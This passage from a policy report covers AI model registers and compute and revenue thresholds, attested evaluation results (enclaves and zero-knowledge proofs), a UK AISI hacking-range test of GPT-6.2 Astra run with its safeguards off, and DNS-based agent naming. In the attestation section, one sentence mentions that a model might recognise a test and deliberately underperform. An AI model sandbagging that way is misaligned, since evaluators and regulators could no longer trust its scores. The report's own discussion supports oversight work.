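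| California's SB 53 | The same two thresholds | No register, only documents that developers publish | The documents, on developers' websites | Up to $1 million per violation |

China's system began with rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021 and later expanded to generative AI. Providers file basic details within ten days of launching a covered algorithm. McKernon and colleagues say the system's main purpose is to manage AI's effect on public opinion. Generative services must also pass a safety assessment before launch, which makes their filing close to a permit. The Cyberspace Administration of China had listed 346 generative services by the end of March 2025. Apps built on a listed model must display its name and filing number, so users can trace an app to an entry.

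The EU's high-risk database covers uses of AI rather than models. One model could appear in many entries, such as those for a hiring tool and an exam marker, or in none. McKernon and colleagues call it mainly a contact directory. EU law does include a limited version of Hadfield's ban, because a public authority must not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the database. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of these uses.

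A separate EU duty does cover models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model's training has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. The Commission can also add models below that threshold because of their abilities or number of users.

New York opened its registration website on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York Legislature, 2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because the ban covers development, a company can't avoid registering by keeping its model private.

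However, the statement contains little about AI. It gives the company's names, offices, contacts and owners. The statute doesn't require it to name any models, though the state office can ask for more information. Privately held companies must list everyone who owns at least 5%, while publicly traded companies need only list owners of 50% or more, so many of them will have nobody to list. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change. The office will publish the list of developers without their contact details, but the website is behind a login and, as of mid-November, hadn't shown who had registered, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

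The fine for not filing comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Most companies will probably file anyway, because filing costs little. New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets larger penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for failures such as not reporting an incident. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

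Information about individual models appears in transparency reports, which New York and California both require developers to publish for each new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The two states require identical reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Anyone who wants a full list of frontier models has to compile it from the companies' websites.

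### Early access or a licence?

The US government has no comparable public register. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

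Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration now has a licensing system for AI models in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

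The department's export powers don't depend on the framework, so a developer could in theory decline early access and still release its model. But after June, few developers would feel safe doing so. Companies also can't plan around unpublished criteria, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The framework is closer to allocation than to registration, as those terms are used for addresses and chips, because officials influence who may release a model but keep no list that others can consult.

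### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

Lawmakers chose 10^26 operations to single out the most capable models. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that this count includes the later stages of training and called the news bad for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. New York also counts those stages, so a difference in counting can't explain why the models fell below the threshold.

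In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. One such model would be enough to put the company on New York's list. But the duties to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents apply only to frontier models. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations helped someone carry out a deadly attack, its developer wouldn't have to report the attack under this law, even if another model had put the company on the list.

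The efficiency gains that weaken a fixed cap on training will also let more models fall below the threshold. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, partly because it includes improvements made after the initial training. Even at 16 times, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 6 × 10^24 a year later, which is also below the EU's threshold. The higher estimates apply to matching existing capabilities, so they don't mean that the best new models need 16 times less computation each year. But a law meant to cover dangerous capabilities has to cover developers who reach them later as well as those who reach them first.

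The EU's lower threshold will last longer than the American one, and McKernon and colleagues expected officials to keep adjusting theirs. But each cut would extend the register to smaller developers, as a cap that falls every year would.

### Revenue, capability and text prediction

Revenue is easier to check than computation because accountants already audit it. A revenue threshold also spares start-ups from registering, and it doesn't become outdated when better algorithms reduce the computation a model needs. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, since a well-funded laboratory can train a powerful one before it sells anything. New York uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company may not have to register until its model has been in use for months.

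New York requires a company to register only if it has both high revenue and a large training run. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but doesn't have to register. A company with $100 billion in revenue has no duties under the law if all its models stay below 10^26. Requiring either condition instead of both would close these gaps, but the revenue test would have to apply only to companies that train general-purpose models, so that the state doesn't have to register other large businesses such as supermarkets.

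Capability is the trigger closest to what the laws are meant to control. The 10^23 rule in the design by McKernon and colleagues would cover a model that made hacking easier even if it used only a tenth of the computation in New York's threshold. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies. If the developer runs the tests, it can choose easy ones or stop before finding anything. McKernon and colleagues considered the tests of 2024 inadequate and used size, data and computation as substitutes. A fixed capability threshold also goes out of date. Hadfield's, set just above GPT-4, would now cover a very large number of models, including free ones.

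Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it to set common limits on their models, and governments could use it as a trigger. It measures what the computation achieved, so developers couldn't get around it by training more efficiently. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could stay within the limit on pretraining loss and become much more capable afterwards.

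A law could combine these tests by using revenue or spending on AI research to select companies, then requiring each one to list every general-purpose model it trains or uses. Officials could then decide which of those models deserve closer attention. This would avoid most arguments over whether a training run exceeded a threshold, but it would miss a small group with an unusually dangerous model.

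### Entries that don't match

Merging the existing registers would not produce a global one. Suppose a German company adapts a Chinese model to sort job applications and sells the result in Europe and New York. China's list might contain the original developer's chatbot, filed as a public service. The EU database would contain the hiring tool, under the German company's name. New York's register would contain neither product, and might list the Chinese developer only if it was large enough and operated in New York. An official could not tell from these entries that they all involve the same weights.

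Each register also covers only its own government's jurisdiction. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while China's filings cover services offered to the public in China. Unlike duplicate IP addresses, duplicate or contradictory entries in these registers don't break anything, so governments have had no technical reason to coordinate.

A common identifier would let national registers connect entries without exchanging confidential files. It would need one number for the company, one for the model version and one for the product built on it. The legal entity identifier could serve as the company number, and a hash could identify the exact model version where the weights are public. To prevent clashes, each register could take its own block of model numbers from a common pool, as regional internet registries do with addresses. Registers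 would also have to check whether a model already had a number, so that two of them didn't give it different ones.

With such numbers, a regulator who received an incident report could ask which products elsewhere used the same model, and warn the companies that sold them. China's filing numbers already make this possible within China. However, a common number wouldn't make anyone register, and a developer could still leave the number out of a product unless a customer or an app store demanded it.

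McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's registrations, so that a single filing would satisfy several governments. New York already has a limited form of this. Its office can accept incident reports that developers make under an equivalent federal rule, though it still gets a copy. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that US states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing among states is much easier than sharing with the Chinese government, because the states have the same courts and broadly the same interests.

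### Paperwork, secrets and downloads

Filing a few pages every two years is hardly a heavy burden for a developer, and New York's revenue threshold exempts small firms. The paperwork grows if dozens of governments each ask for different forms, which is a good argument for mutual recognition but a weak one against registration. Developers have more reason to worry about the policies that could follow. McKernon and colleagues say their register isn't a first step towards excessive regulation, yet they list licensing, restricted access and mandatory off switches among the policies it could later support. Officials can't regulate models they don't know about, so anyone who opposes those policies has a reason to oppose the register too.

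A register that described every leading model's design, security and data centres would be valuable to spies and competitors. Registers can limit the damage from a theft by collecting less, and a stolen copy of New York's would reveal little beyond ownership and contacts. But the public also loses when officials keep everything confidential. New York's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, and people will see only anonymous totals, starting in 2028. Publishing a model's name, developer and registration status would reveal almost nothing of commercial value, and customers need that information to refuse unregistered models.

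Open-weight models are the hardest case. Removing one from the register doesn't delete anyone's copy, and a foreign developer with no local office can ignore the fine. New York's definition of a frontier developer also leaves out most people who modify published models, because it covers only those who use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations themselves. Registration before release would at least record who published the original model and what tests they ran. A ban on using unregistered models could be enforced against companies that build products on them, even if the law couldn't reach the developer, but it would do very little to stop someone running a downloaded copy at home.

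## Can evaluation results be attested and looked up?

A legal register identifies a model's developer, but officials and customers may also want to know how the model performed in tests. Developers and outside testers publish these results in reports, blog posts and tables, and readers mostly have to take them on trust.

A score is hard to interpret without the conditions that produced it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions. A compressed copy scored 51.4%, or 57.4% excluding answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The full-precision model scored 58.9%, and the published figure for prompts that include five worked examples is 66.7%. A database that left out these conditions could list all four numbers as "Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU".

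A record that others can check has to tie an evaluation score to the exact model, its settings and safeguards, the test and its version, the scoring method, the tester and the date. The weights, the questions and the scoring program are files, so the tester can hash them, put the hashes in one record with the score, and sign the record.

The hash of the weights doesn't fully determine how a model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company trained the model to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore get different answers from the same weights, so the record has to state whether the tester was flagged.

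### An entry for the Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the models had to hack into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has no deliberately planted way in. The entry below, for GPT-6.2 Astra, uses details from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The last column shows what a machine could attest in principle.

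| Field | Entry | Machine or tester's word? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Machine, by hashing the weights |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off | Machine, if it records every filter and setting |
| Instructions | The objective and nothing else | Machine, from a log |
| Test | Zero Energy, with software patches from before September 2026 and one Windows protection off | Machine, by hashing the network's disks |
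| Starting position | A computer with network access but no company login; a router error also let the model fake connections from inside | Machine for the configuration, tester for the fact that it was an error |
| Defenders | Automated protection on the computers, but no people or AI responding to the attack | Tester |
| Scoring | Success meant recovering the hash of the research network's administrator password | Machine |
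| Result | 12 successes in 12 runs; median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 | Machine for each run, tester for the number of runs |
| Tester | AISI, which built the network with the security firm SpecterOps; the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design | Signature for AISI, tester for the others |
| Date | Tested 10–13 November, published 1 December 2026 | Time-stamping service |

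The router error shows why the tester's own account matters. A machine can hash the router's configuration file, but a faulty file produces just as valid a hash as a correct one. Someone at AISI had to notice that the error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. Zorz also reports that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which AISI considers unusual for a company today. A security chief who looked up only "12 out of 12" would not learn about the router error or how the network differed from a typical company's.

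The number of runs also matters, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving out that run seems fair, but a tester who is free to drop runs can inflate a score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, and its developer runs the test 20 times and publishes only the best score, which would average about 69%. Entering each run in a transparency log before it starts would prevent this, because readers could then see that a result was missing.

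### A signature from a trusted tester

The easiest way to attest a result is for the tester to sign the whole record. Signing adds almost no computation to the test, however large the model is, and anyone with the tester's certificate can check the signature in a fraction of a second. The signed record can also include facts that no machine could attest, such as that no defenders were present.

But the signature proves only that the tester, such as AISI, vouches for the record. A tester can make mistakes or depend on the developer for money and access, and governments may distrust each other's institutes. A tester who reaches a model over the internet also can't be sure which weights produced the answers. Readers would need a list of trusted testers, and somebody would have to decide who belongs on it.

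### Running the test where nobody can interfere

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose contents are encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read or change them. Like recent AI chips, these processors have a secret key, which they use to sign a statement of exactly which program is running in the enclave.

In the 2025 design by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer and the tester each check that statement before sending anything. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the tester sends the encrypted questions and scoring program, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the program. The record goes into a transparency log.

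Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests on the small Llama model. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU outside an enclave. At those speeds, a test that generates a million tokens would take more than six days instead of under an hour and a half. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

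The prototype also ran short of memory, so it tested a compressed copy with about four bits per weight. The enclave can do the compression and sign a statement that links the copy's hash to the original's. That proves which model the copy came from, but the copy's score can still differ from the original's by several percentage points. The largest models need many GPUs, and in 2025 the enclave's protection covered only one.

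Researchers have published physical attacks on protected hardware, including a 2025 memory attack called BadRAM. Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The developer and tester could repeat the test on several manufacturers' hardware, so readers could choose which manufacturer to trust. But each extra enclave is another place the weights or questions could leak from.

### Proving a score without showing the weights

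A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The developer then runs the test and computes a proof that those weights produced the reported score on the test questions. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the test.

A model does billions of multiplications and additions for each token, so a checker who tested only a few of them would probably miss a single false step. Proof systems avoid this problem by turning the numbers in the computation into polynomials, formulas such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. Two different polynomials of degree 100 can agree at no more than 100 points. If the checker picks a point at random from a trillion, the chance that a false polynomial matches the true one there is at most one in ten billion.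 Real systems choose from far more points.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first complete demonstration of such proofs for evaluations, mostly on small models such as ones that read handwritten digits. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers language models with up to 13 billion weights. The developer commits to the weights before the tester chooses the questions, so the developer can't train the model on them. For 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Liang and colleagues got these proving times by adding up times they measured for separate components on made-up inputs. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The commitment takes the developer about two minutes per billion weights, once per model.

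The time to prove a test result is roughly *k* × *P* × *T*, where *P* is the number of weights, *T* is the number of tokens, and *k* depends on the proof system. *Sable* (2026) presents a new proof system and compares its *k* with those of zkLLM (2024) and FlashProve (2026). The table applies each *k* to a hypothetical test of 500 questions, each 1,000 tokens long including its answer, on a model with 100 billion weights.

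| System | *k*, in trillionths of a second | Time to prove the test on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 30.2 | 17 days |
| Liang and colleagues | About 20 | 11 days |
| *Sable* | 0.48 to 0.75 | 7 to 10 hours |
| FlashProve | 0.56 | 8 hours |

Part of the improvement comes from faster GPUs, and *Sable*'s proofs don't yet hide the weights. FlashProve does hide them, but its figure counts only the weights that the model uses for each token, which in many large models are a small share of the total. Longer texts take more computation than the formula suggests, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Slow systems are also still in use. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, takes about 525 seconds on an ordinary processor.

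Some older estimates of proving time were too high. A developer can let the model finish its answer and then prove all of it at once, and *Sable*'s figure for zkLLM implies that one 803-second proof covers about 2,000 tokens. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that assumes 803 seconds for each token, which would mean 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs much less computation but gives weaker assurance. The company running the model commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, then reveals only those along one path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. The method assumes that a different model would produce recognisably different values, which is plausible but not mathematically guaranteed.

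Proofs work better for tests with fixed questions than for tests like Zero Energy, where the model acts on other computers. A proof could show that GPT-6.2 Astra issued certain commands after reading certain replies, but not that the replies came from a well-defended network. AISI would have to run the whole simulated network in protected hardware or ask readers to trust its claim about the network. The developer also sees the questions when it computes the proof, so the tester needs new ones next time, whereas an enclave can keep the questions secret.

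### What a genuine score leaves open

Attestation can show that a particular model produced a particular score, but not that the test measures the risk that matters. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the company's Hard challenges and none of its Elite ones. The same model succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest network. Both results can be correct, because the targets differed. Difficulty labels aren't a reliable guide to this either, since the model solved a smaller share of Irregular's Medium challenges (30%) than of its Hard ones. Liang and colleagues warn that their own certificates don't guarantee a model's safety more broadly.

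A success is also stronger evidence than a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes prove that it could break into that network under those conditions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but AISI says that better supporting software, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve results. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, as Schnabl and colleagues mention, and the signature on its low score would still be valid. Attestation is therefore better at showing that a model is capable than that it is harmless, although regulators more often need evidence of harmlessness.

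The tested model may also differ from the one the public uses. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, several days before OpenAI launched the model. AISI says its results don't represent the model's performance with safeguards on. Someone who looked up the score would therefore learn much less about what an ordinary customer might do with the model than about what someone who stole the weights might do.

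Schnabl and colleagues would solve part of this by also serving customers from an enclave. It would run only weights whose hash matched the tested model's, and it would sign every answer. South and colleagues suggest that customers who have received an answer could instead challenge the company to prove that the tested weights produced it. The company would have to save some data about each answer but would generate proofs only for answers that customers challenged. If it used another model for 1% of answers, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching it, just as 300 random inspections would for missing chips.

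### Today's databases of results

People can already look up many results, but not in one place or under common identifiers. HELM, a Stanford University project, publishes scores for many models on the same tests, and COMPL-AI offers a set of tests based on the EU's AI Act. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 systems, but it describes overall trends rather than listing individual results. AISI also offers Inspect, a free program that runs tests and saves each run's settings, messages and scores in a standard log. A 2025 proposal called Audit Cards sets out what auditors should report about their work, and Schnabl and colleagues cite it as evidence that current audits are often hard to reproduce or verify.

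These projects mostly identify models by product name, and a company can change the model behind a name. To combine their results reliably, the projects would need a hash or number for each version of a model or test. They would also need a way to correct entries. For example, if AISI fixed the router and repeated its test, the old result should stay on record with a link to the new one. A transparency log would keep both results.

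### Who would refuse an unsigned score?

Unlike a chip, a published test result is useful only if it convinces someone. Most customers now accept the tables that developers publish themselves. If banks, insurers and regulators refused unsigned scores, developers would have a strong reason to get them signed, much as networks have a reason to register addresses.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will create some demand for stronger evidence by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The law has the same computation and revenue thresholds and the same maximum penalties as New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing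 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), thinks the Illinois law may begin a new phase of regulation in which companies must let outsiders verify what they disclose.

As DLA Piper (2026) explains, the auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the part of the law about safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor doesn't certify any scores. But if a company promises in its framework to run certain tests before each release, the auditor will want evidence that they took place, which signed records would provide. Zero-knowledge proofs would add little here, because the law gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. Such proofs would be more useful to people without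 that access, such as customers or foreign governments.

A signed evaluation result remains identifiable over time, but it applies to only one version of a model, so a fine-tuned copy needs a new test. A register could be fairly complete for tests of unreleased models with the safeguards off, because only a few bodies get to run them, whereas anyone can test a model whose weights are public. Checking a signature or a proof is quick, but judging the quality of the test takes an expert.

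Evaluations do worst on the last condition because a developer can gain by keeping a worrying result private. Attestation makes withheld results easier to spot if customers expect a result for every new model and ask about any that are missing. But a developer can also avoid a worrying result by choosing an easy test, and the signed score would look as official as one from Zero Energy.

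## Can AI agents be named and found through the domain name system?

An agent that offers a service needs other programs to find it. Suppose a travel company runs an agent that books hotel rooms. Before a customer's agent can use it, the customer's agent has to learn its network address, check that it belongs to the travel company, and find out what it can do. If the company registers a name that leads to this information, it gets bookings that it would otherwise lose. Registering a service agent therefore benefits its owner directly, unlike registering a chip or a model.

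Claude agents can find other Claude agents by name, and ChatGPT agents can find other ChatGPT agents, but neither has a built-in way to find the other, according to *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026). A name that works on every platform needs a registry that everyone already uses, and the domain name system (DNS) is the obvious candidate.

### Why not give each agent an IP address?

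IPv6 has more than enough addresses for every agent. An ordinary home connection alone comes with at least 2^64, or about 18 million for each of a trillion agents. But an address marks a place on the network, and agents move. If the travel company switches cloud providers, its agent gets a new address, because each provider assigns addresses from its own blocks. An agent may also run on fifty machines at once or share a single machine with dozens of other agents.

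An agent that kept its IP address when it moved to another network would need its own entry in the world's routing tables. A billion agents with their own routes would make the global IPv6 table more than 4,500 times as long. Networks also generally ignore IPv6 announcements for blocks smaller than 2^80 addresses, including announcements for a single address.

An IP address proves little about who is using it, because the hosting company signs the route authorisation for the whole block and may later give the same address to another customer. Engineers can derive half of an IPv6 address from the hash of a key, which lets the key's holder prove that the address is theirs, but the other half still changes when the agent moves. A domain name avoids these problems because its holder can keep the name and change the address it leads to.

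### One lookup, step by step

DNS-AID, one of several designs under discussion at the IETF, uses ordinary domain names. If the booking agent's name is hotels.example.com, the customer's agent requests the service record for that name, and the request follows the usual referrals down from the root. The record lists the server to contact and the protocol to use, such as MCP (developed by Anthropic to connect models with outside tools) or A2A (developed by Google for communication between agents). It also contains other details about the agent, or pointers to them.

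The reply carries a digital signature under DNSSEC, a system in which each level of the naming hierarchy certifies the key of the level below. The customer's agent can trace the signature up to the root's key and reject a forged reply. DNS-AID requires DNSSEC, but only a small minority of .com names have it today.

A second lookup fetches a hash of the certificate that the server should present. When the customer's agent connects, it hashes the certificate it receives and compares the two hashes. This check would have stopped the Softaculous attacker, whose certificate had a different hash from the company's. Some entries in the service record refer to outside registries, so the agent may need further lookups before it connects.

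If every check succeeds, whoever controls example.com vouches for this server. The checks don't show the customer's agent who that is, or whether the booking agent does its job well.

### Does it all fit in one reply?

Each extra lookup takes time and can fail, so engineers would like to put everything in one record. DNS replies usually travel as a single packet, and operators recommend keeping them under 1,232 bytes. Networks may split a larger reply and lose some of the pieces, or the two sides may have to switch to a slower kind of connection.

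In June 2026 Seethiraju and colleagues estimated how large such a record would be. Few public agents existed to measure, so they used 119,757 web addresses of online services to estimate the length of an agent's address. For an agent's capabilities, they took 62,739 entries from an index of MCP servers, which offer tools to AI models, and extracted the tools' names from the servers' code.

| Part of the reply | Bytes | Running total |
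|---|---|---|
| Agent's web address | 108 | 108 |
| Names of its tools | 494 | 602 |
| Protocol | 7 | 609 |
| DNSSEC signature, using an older and longer type | 296 | 905 |
| Hash of the certificate | 35 | 940 |
| Domain name and other standard fields | 86 | 1,026 |

The total is 83% of the limit. The estimate for tools is deliberately generous, allowing for 19 names of 26 characters each. Nine in ten servers had at most 19 tools, and nine in ten had tool names of at most 26 characters. With the shorter signatures that many operators now prefer, the total falls to 834 bytes.

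Some agents' tool names would still not fit. The estimate leaves 206 bytes to spare, so a record has room for about 700 characters of tool names. The 95th percentile was 572 characters and the 99th was 1,918, so between 1% and 5% of servers would exceed the limit. These percentiles cover only the 13,607 servers whose code contained tool names that the researchers' program could detect. Servers over the limit could list a summary such as "hotel booking" instead of every tool.

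All four researchers work for Verisign, which runs the .com registry and would gain if agents used domain names. Anyone can repeat their arithmetic, so their affiliation matters mainly for their conclusion that DNS is ideally suited to the job. They measured only the size of a record and have yet to compare the speed of rival designs.

### A new directory, an index or a company's list

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposed a separate directory with stricter checks. Each name starts with the protocol. The rest gives the agent, its capability, its provider and its version, as in textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1. To register an agent, its operator submits the agent's details and public key. A registration authority verifies the operator's identity, then has a certificate authority issue a certificate for the key. When someone looks the agent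 up, the directory finds the newest compatible version, verifies its signature and certificate, and returns an address that the searcher can reuse for five minutes by default.

The directory could also test what an agent can do. For example, if an agent claims to judge the mood of texts, the directory could send it a text whose mood is already known and check the answer. An operator could switch to a cheaper model after its agent passes, so the directory would have to repeat its tests without revealing that they were tests.

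People rush to register new names, so somebody other than Acme could get AcmeCorp first. Huang and colleagues concede that the directory might need a body like ICANN to settle such disputes. The second version of ANS, from April 2026, largely avoids this problem by building on domain names, which already have dispute procedures. Seethiraju and colleagues point out that it still needs a lookup in an ANS registry on top of several DNS lookups.

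By contrast, *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) argues that DNS can't handle billions or trillions of agents that change their details every few seconds. Its proposed NANDA index would keep only a signed record of at most 120 bytes for each agent, which points to a longer signed description stored elsewhere. The operator could update the description without changing the index. Records for a trillion agents would take up at most 120 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives.

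The case against DNS is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A domain record can also point to a signed description, and the domain's holder can set the record to expire within seconds or minutes. NANDA's more distinctive features are in the descriptions. An auditor or trade body can sign a claim about an agent, so users needn't rely on its operator's word, but they would need a trust list to decide which auditors to believe. A searcher can also fetch the description through a third party, which hides the searcher's identity from the agent's operator but adds 30 to 60 milliseconds.

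Protocol projects and companies also run their own registries. The official MCP registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, requires publishers to prove they control a domain before using a name based on it. Large software companies have agent stores, which NANDA would link to instead of replacing. A store can inspect agents before listing them and remove a fraudulent one within minutes, but its owner also sets the fees and rules.

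| Design | Who issues the name | Who vouches for the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain records, such as DNS-AID | Existing domain registries | The domain's holder | No check on who the holder is |
| ANS, 2025 version | A new directory | A registration authority | Everyone has to accept a new authority |
| NANDA | The index or an outside registry | Whoever signs the description | Users must choose which signers to trust |
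| Company store | The company | The company | The agent can't take its name elsewhere |

### Esther Dyson's case for .agent

All the DNS-based designs work with names under .com. A new ending could add rules about who may have a name, as .edu does for American colleges. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, argues for a strict ".agent" registry in *A critical and timely question*. She discloses that she is a named adviser to the Agent Community Foundation, the group behind the proposal, but says her interest isn't financial.

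Dyson argues that the best way to enforce accountability is to link each AI agent to people who can suffer consequences, because threats work on people and not on AI. A court can't usefully jail an agent, which doesn't fear death and which its owner can copy or alter. Dyson wants owners to be transparent about their agents and liable for them, and wants everyone who registers an agent to carry liability insurance. Dyson would trust an insurer's judgement of an agent over a marketing firm's, because the insurer loses money if it is wrong.

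Insurance would make names more expensive, which Dyson calls "good friction". The expense would be a real obstacle for a student who offers a free agent, and insurers have little history of losses to set prices from. The duties in the application itself are more modest. Under its proposed policy, someone identifiable must accept responsibility for the agents under each name, and anyone who deals with an agent can verify that someone has done so, according to Nemethi's *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (2026). The responsible person's identity could stay private until there was a real need to reveal it. The group offered these policies as terms of its contract with ICANN, so they would bind it if its application succeeded.

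The rules would cover only operators who chose a .agent name. The Agent Community cites .bank as a model. Only verified, regulated banks can use that ending, but most banks still use others, and customers deal with them anyway. A dishonest agent could likewise operate under .com unless people learned to distrust agents without a .agent name.

### Thirteen applicants for one name

In 2026, ICANN accepted applications for new domain endings for the first time since 2012. CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* reported in October that thirteen applicants, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's registry company, had applied for .agent. OpenAI and Google's company also applied for .mcp. Dyson had named Alibaba Cloud as a supporter of the community bid, but CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* reported that one of the thirteen applicants listed Alibaba Cloud's website as its own.

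A community applicant can beat richer rivals if an independent panel gives it at least 12 points out of 16. Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* lists the maximum scores: six for showing that the community exists, four for how well the name fits it, four for endorsements and two for registration policies. The duties central to Dyson's case fall under registration policies, so they can earn at most two points. A bid with full marks for policies and endorsements but half marks for the rest would score 11 and fail. The name's fit could be a problem, since estate agents and insurance agents are also called agents.

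If no community bid wins, the name will probably go to an ICANN auction, because this round's rules forbid private deals between applicants. In the last round, .app, which also had 13 applicants, sold for $25 million, and .web sold for $135 million, according to CircleID's *What ICANN’s Contention Sets Reveal About New gTLD Values*. Dyson says the foundation can't afford to win a standard auction.

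A decision on .agent is a long way off. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* reports that ICANN confirmed 1,610 applications on 17 November and will take formal objections until 16 March 2027. CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026) notes that ICANN has set no date for settling contests between applicants. Some applicants for other names have since switched to their second choice, so the number competing for .agent may also have changed.

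The Agent Community's own specification for finding agents already works on ordinary domains, and a company that disliked the new registry's terms could keep its .com name. Nemethi therefore overstated the stakes in telling Dyson that a commercial winner of the registry would probably control the naming of "every AI agent on the internet".

### Agents that serve and agents that visit

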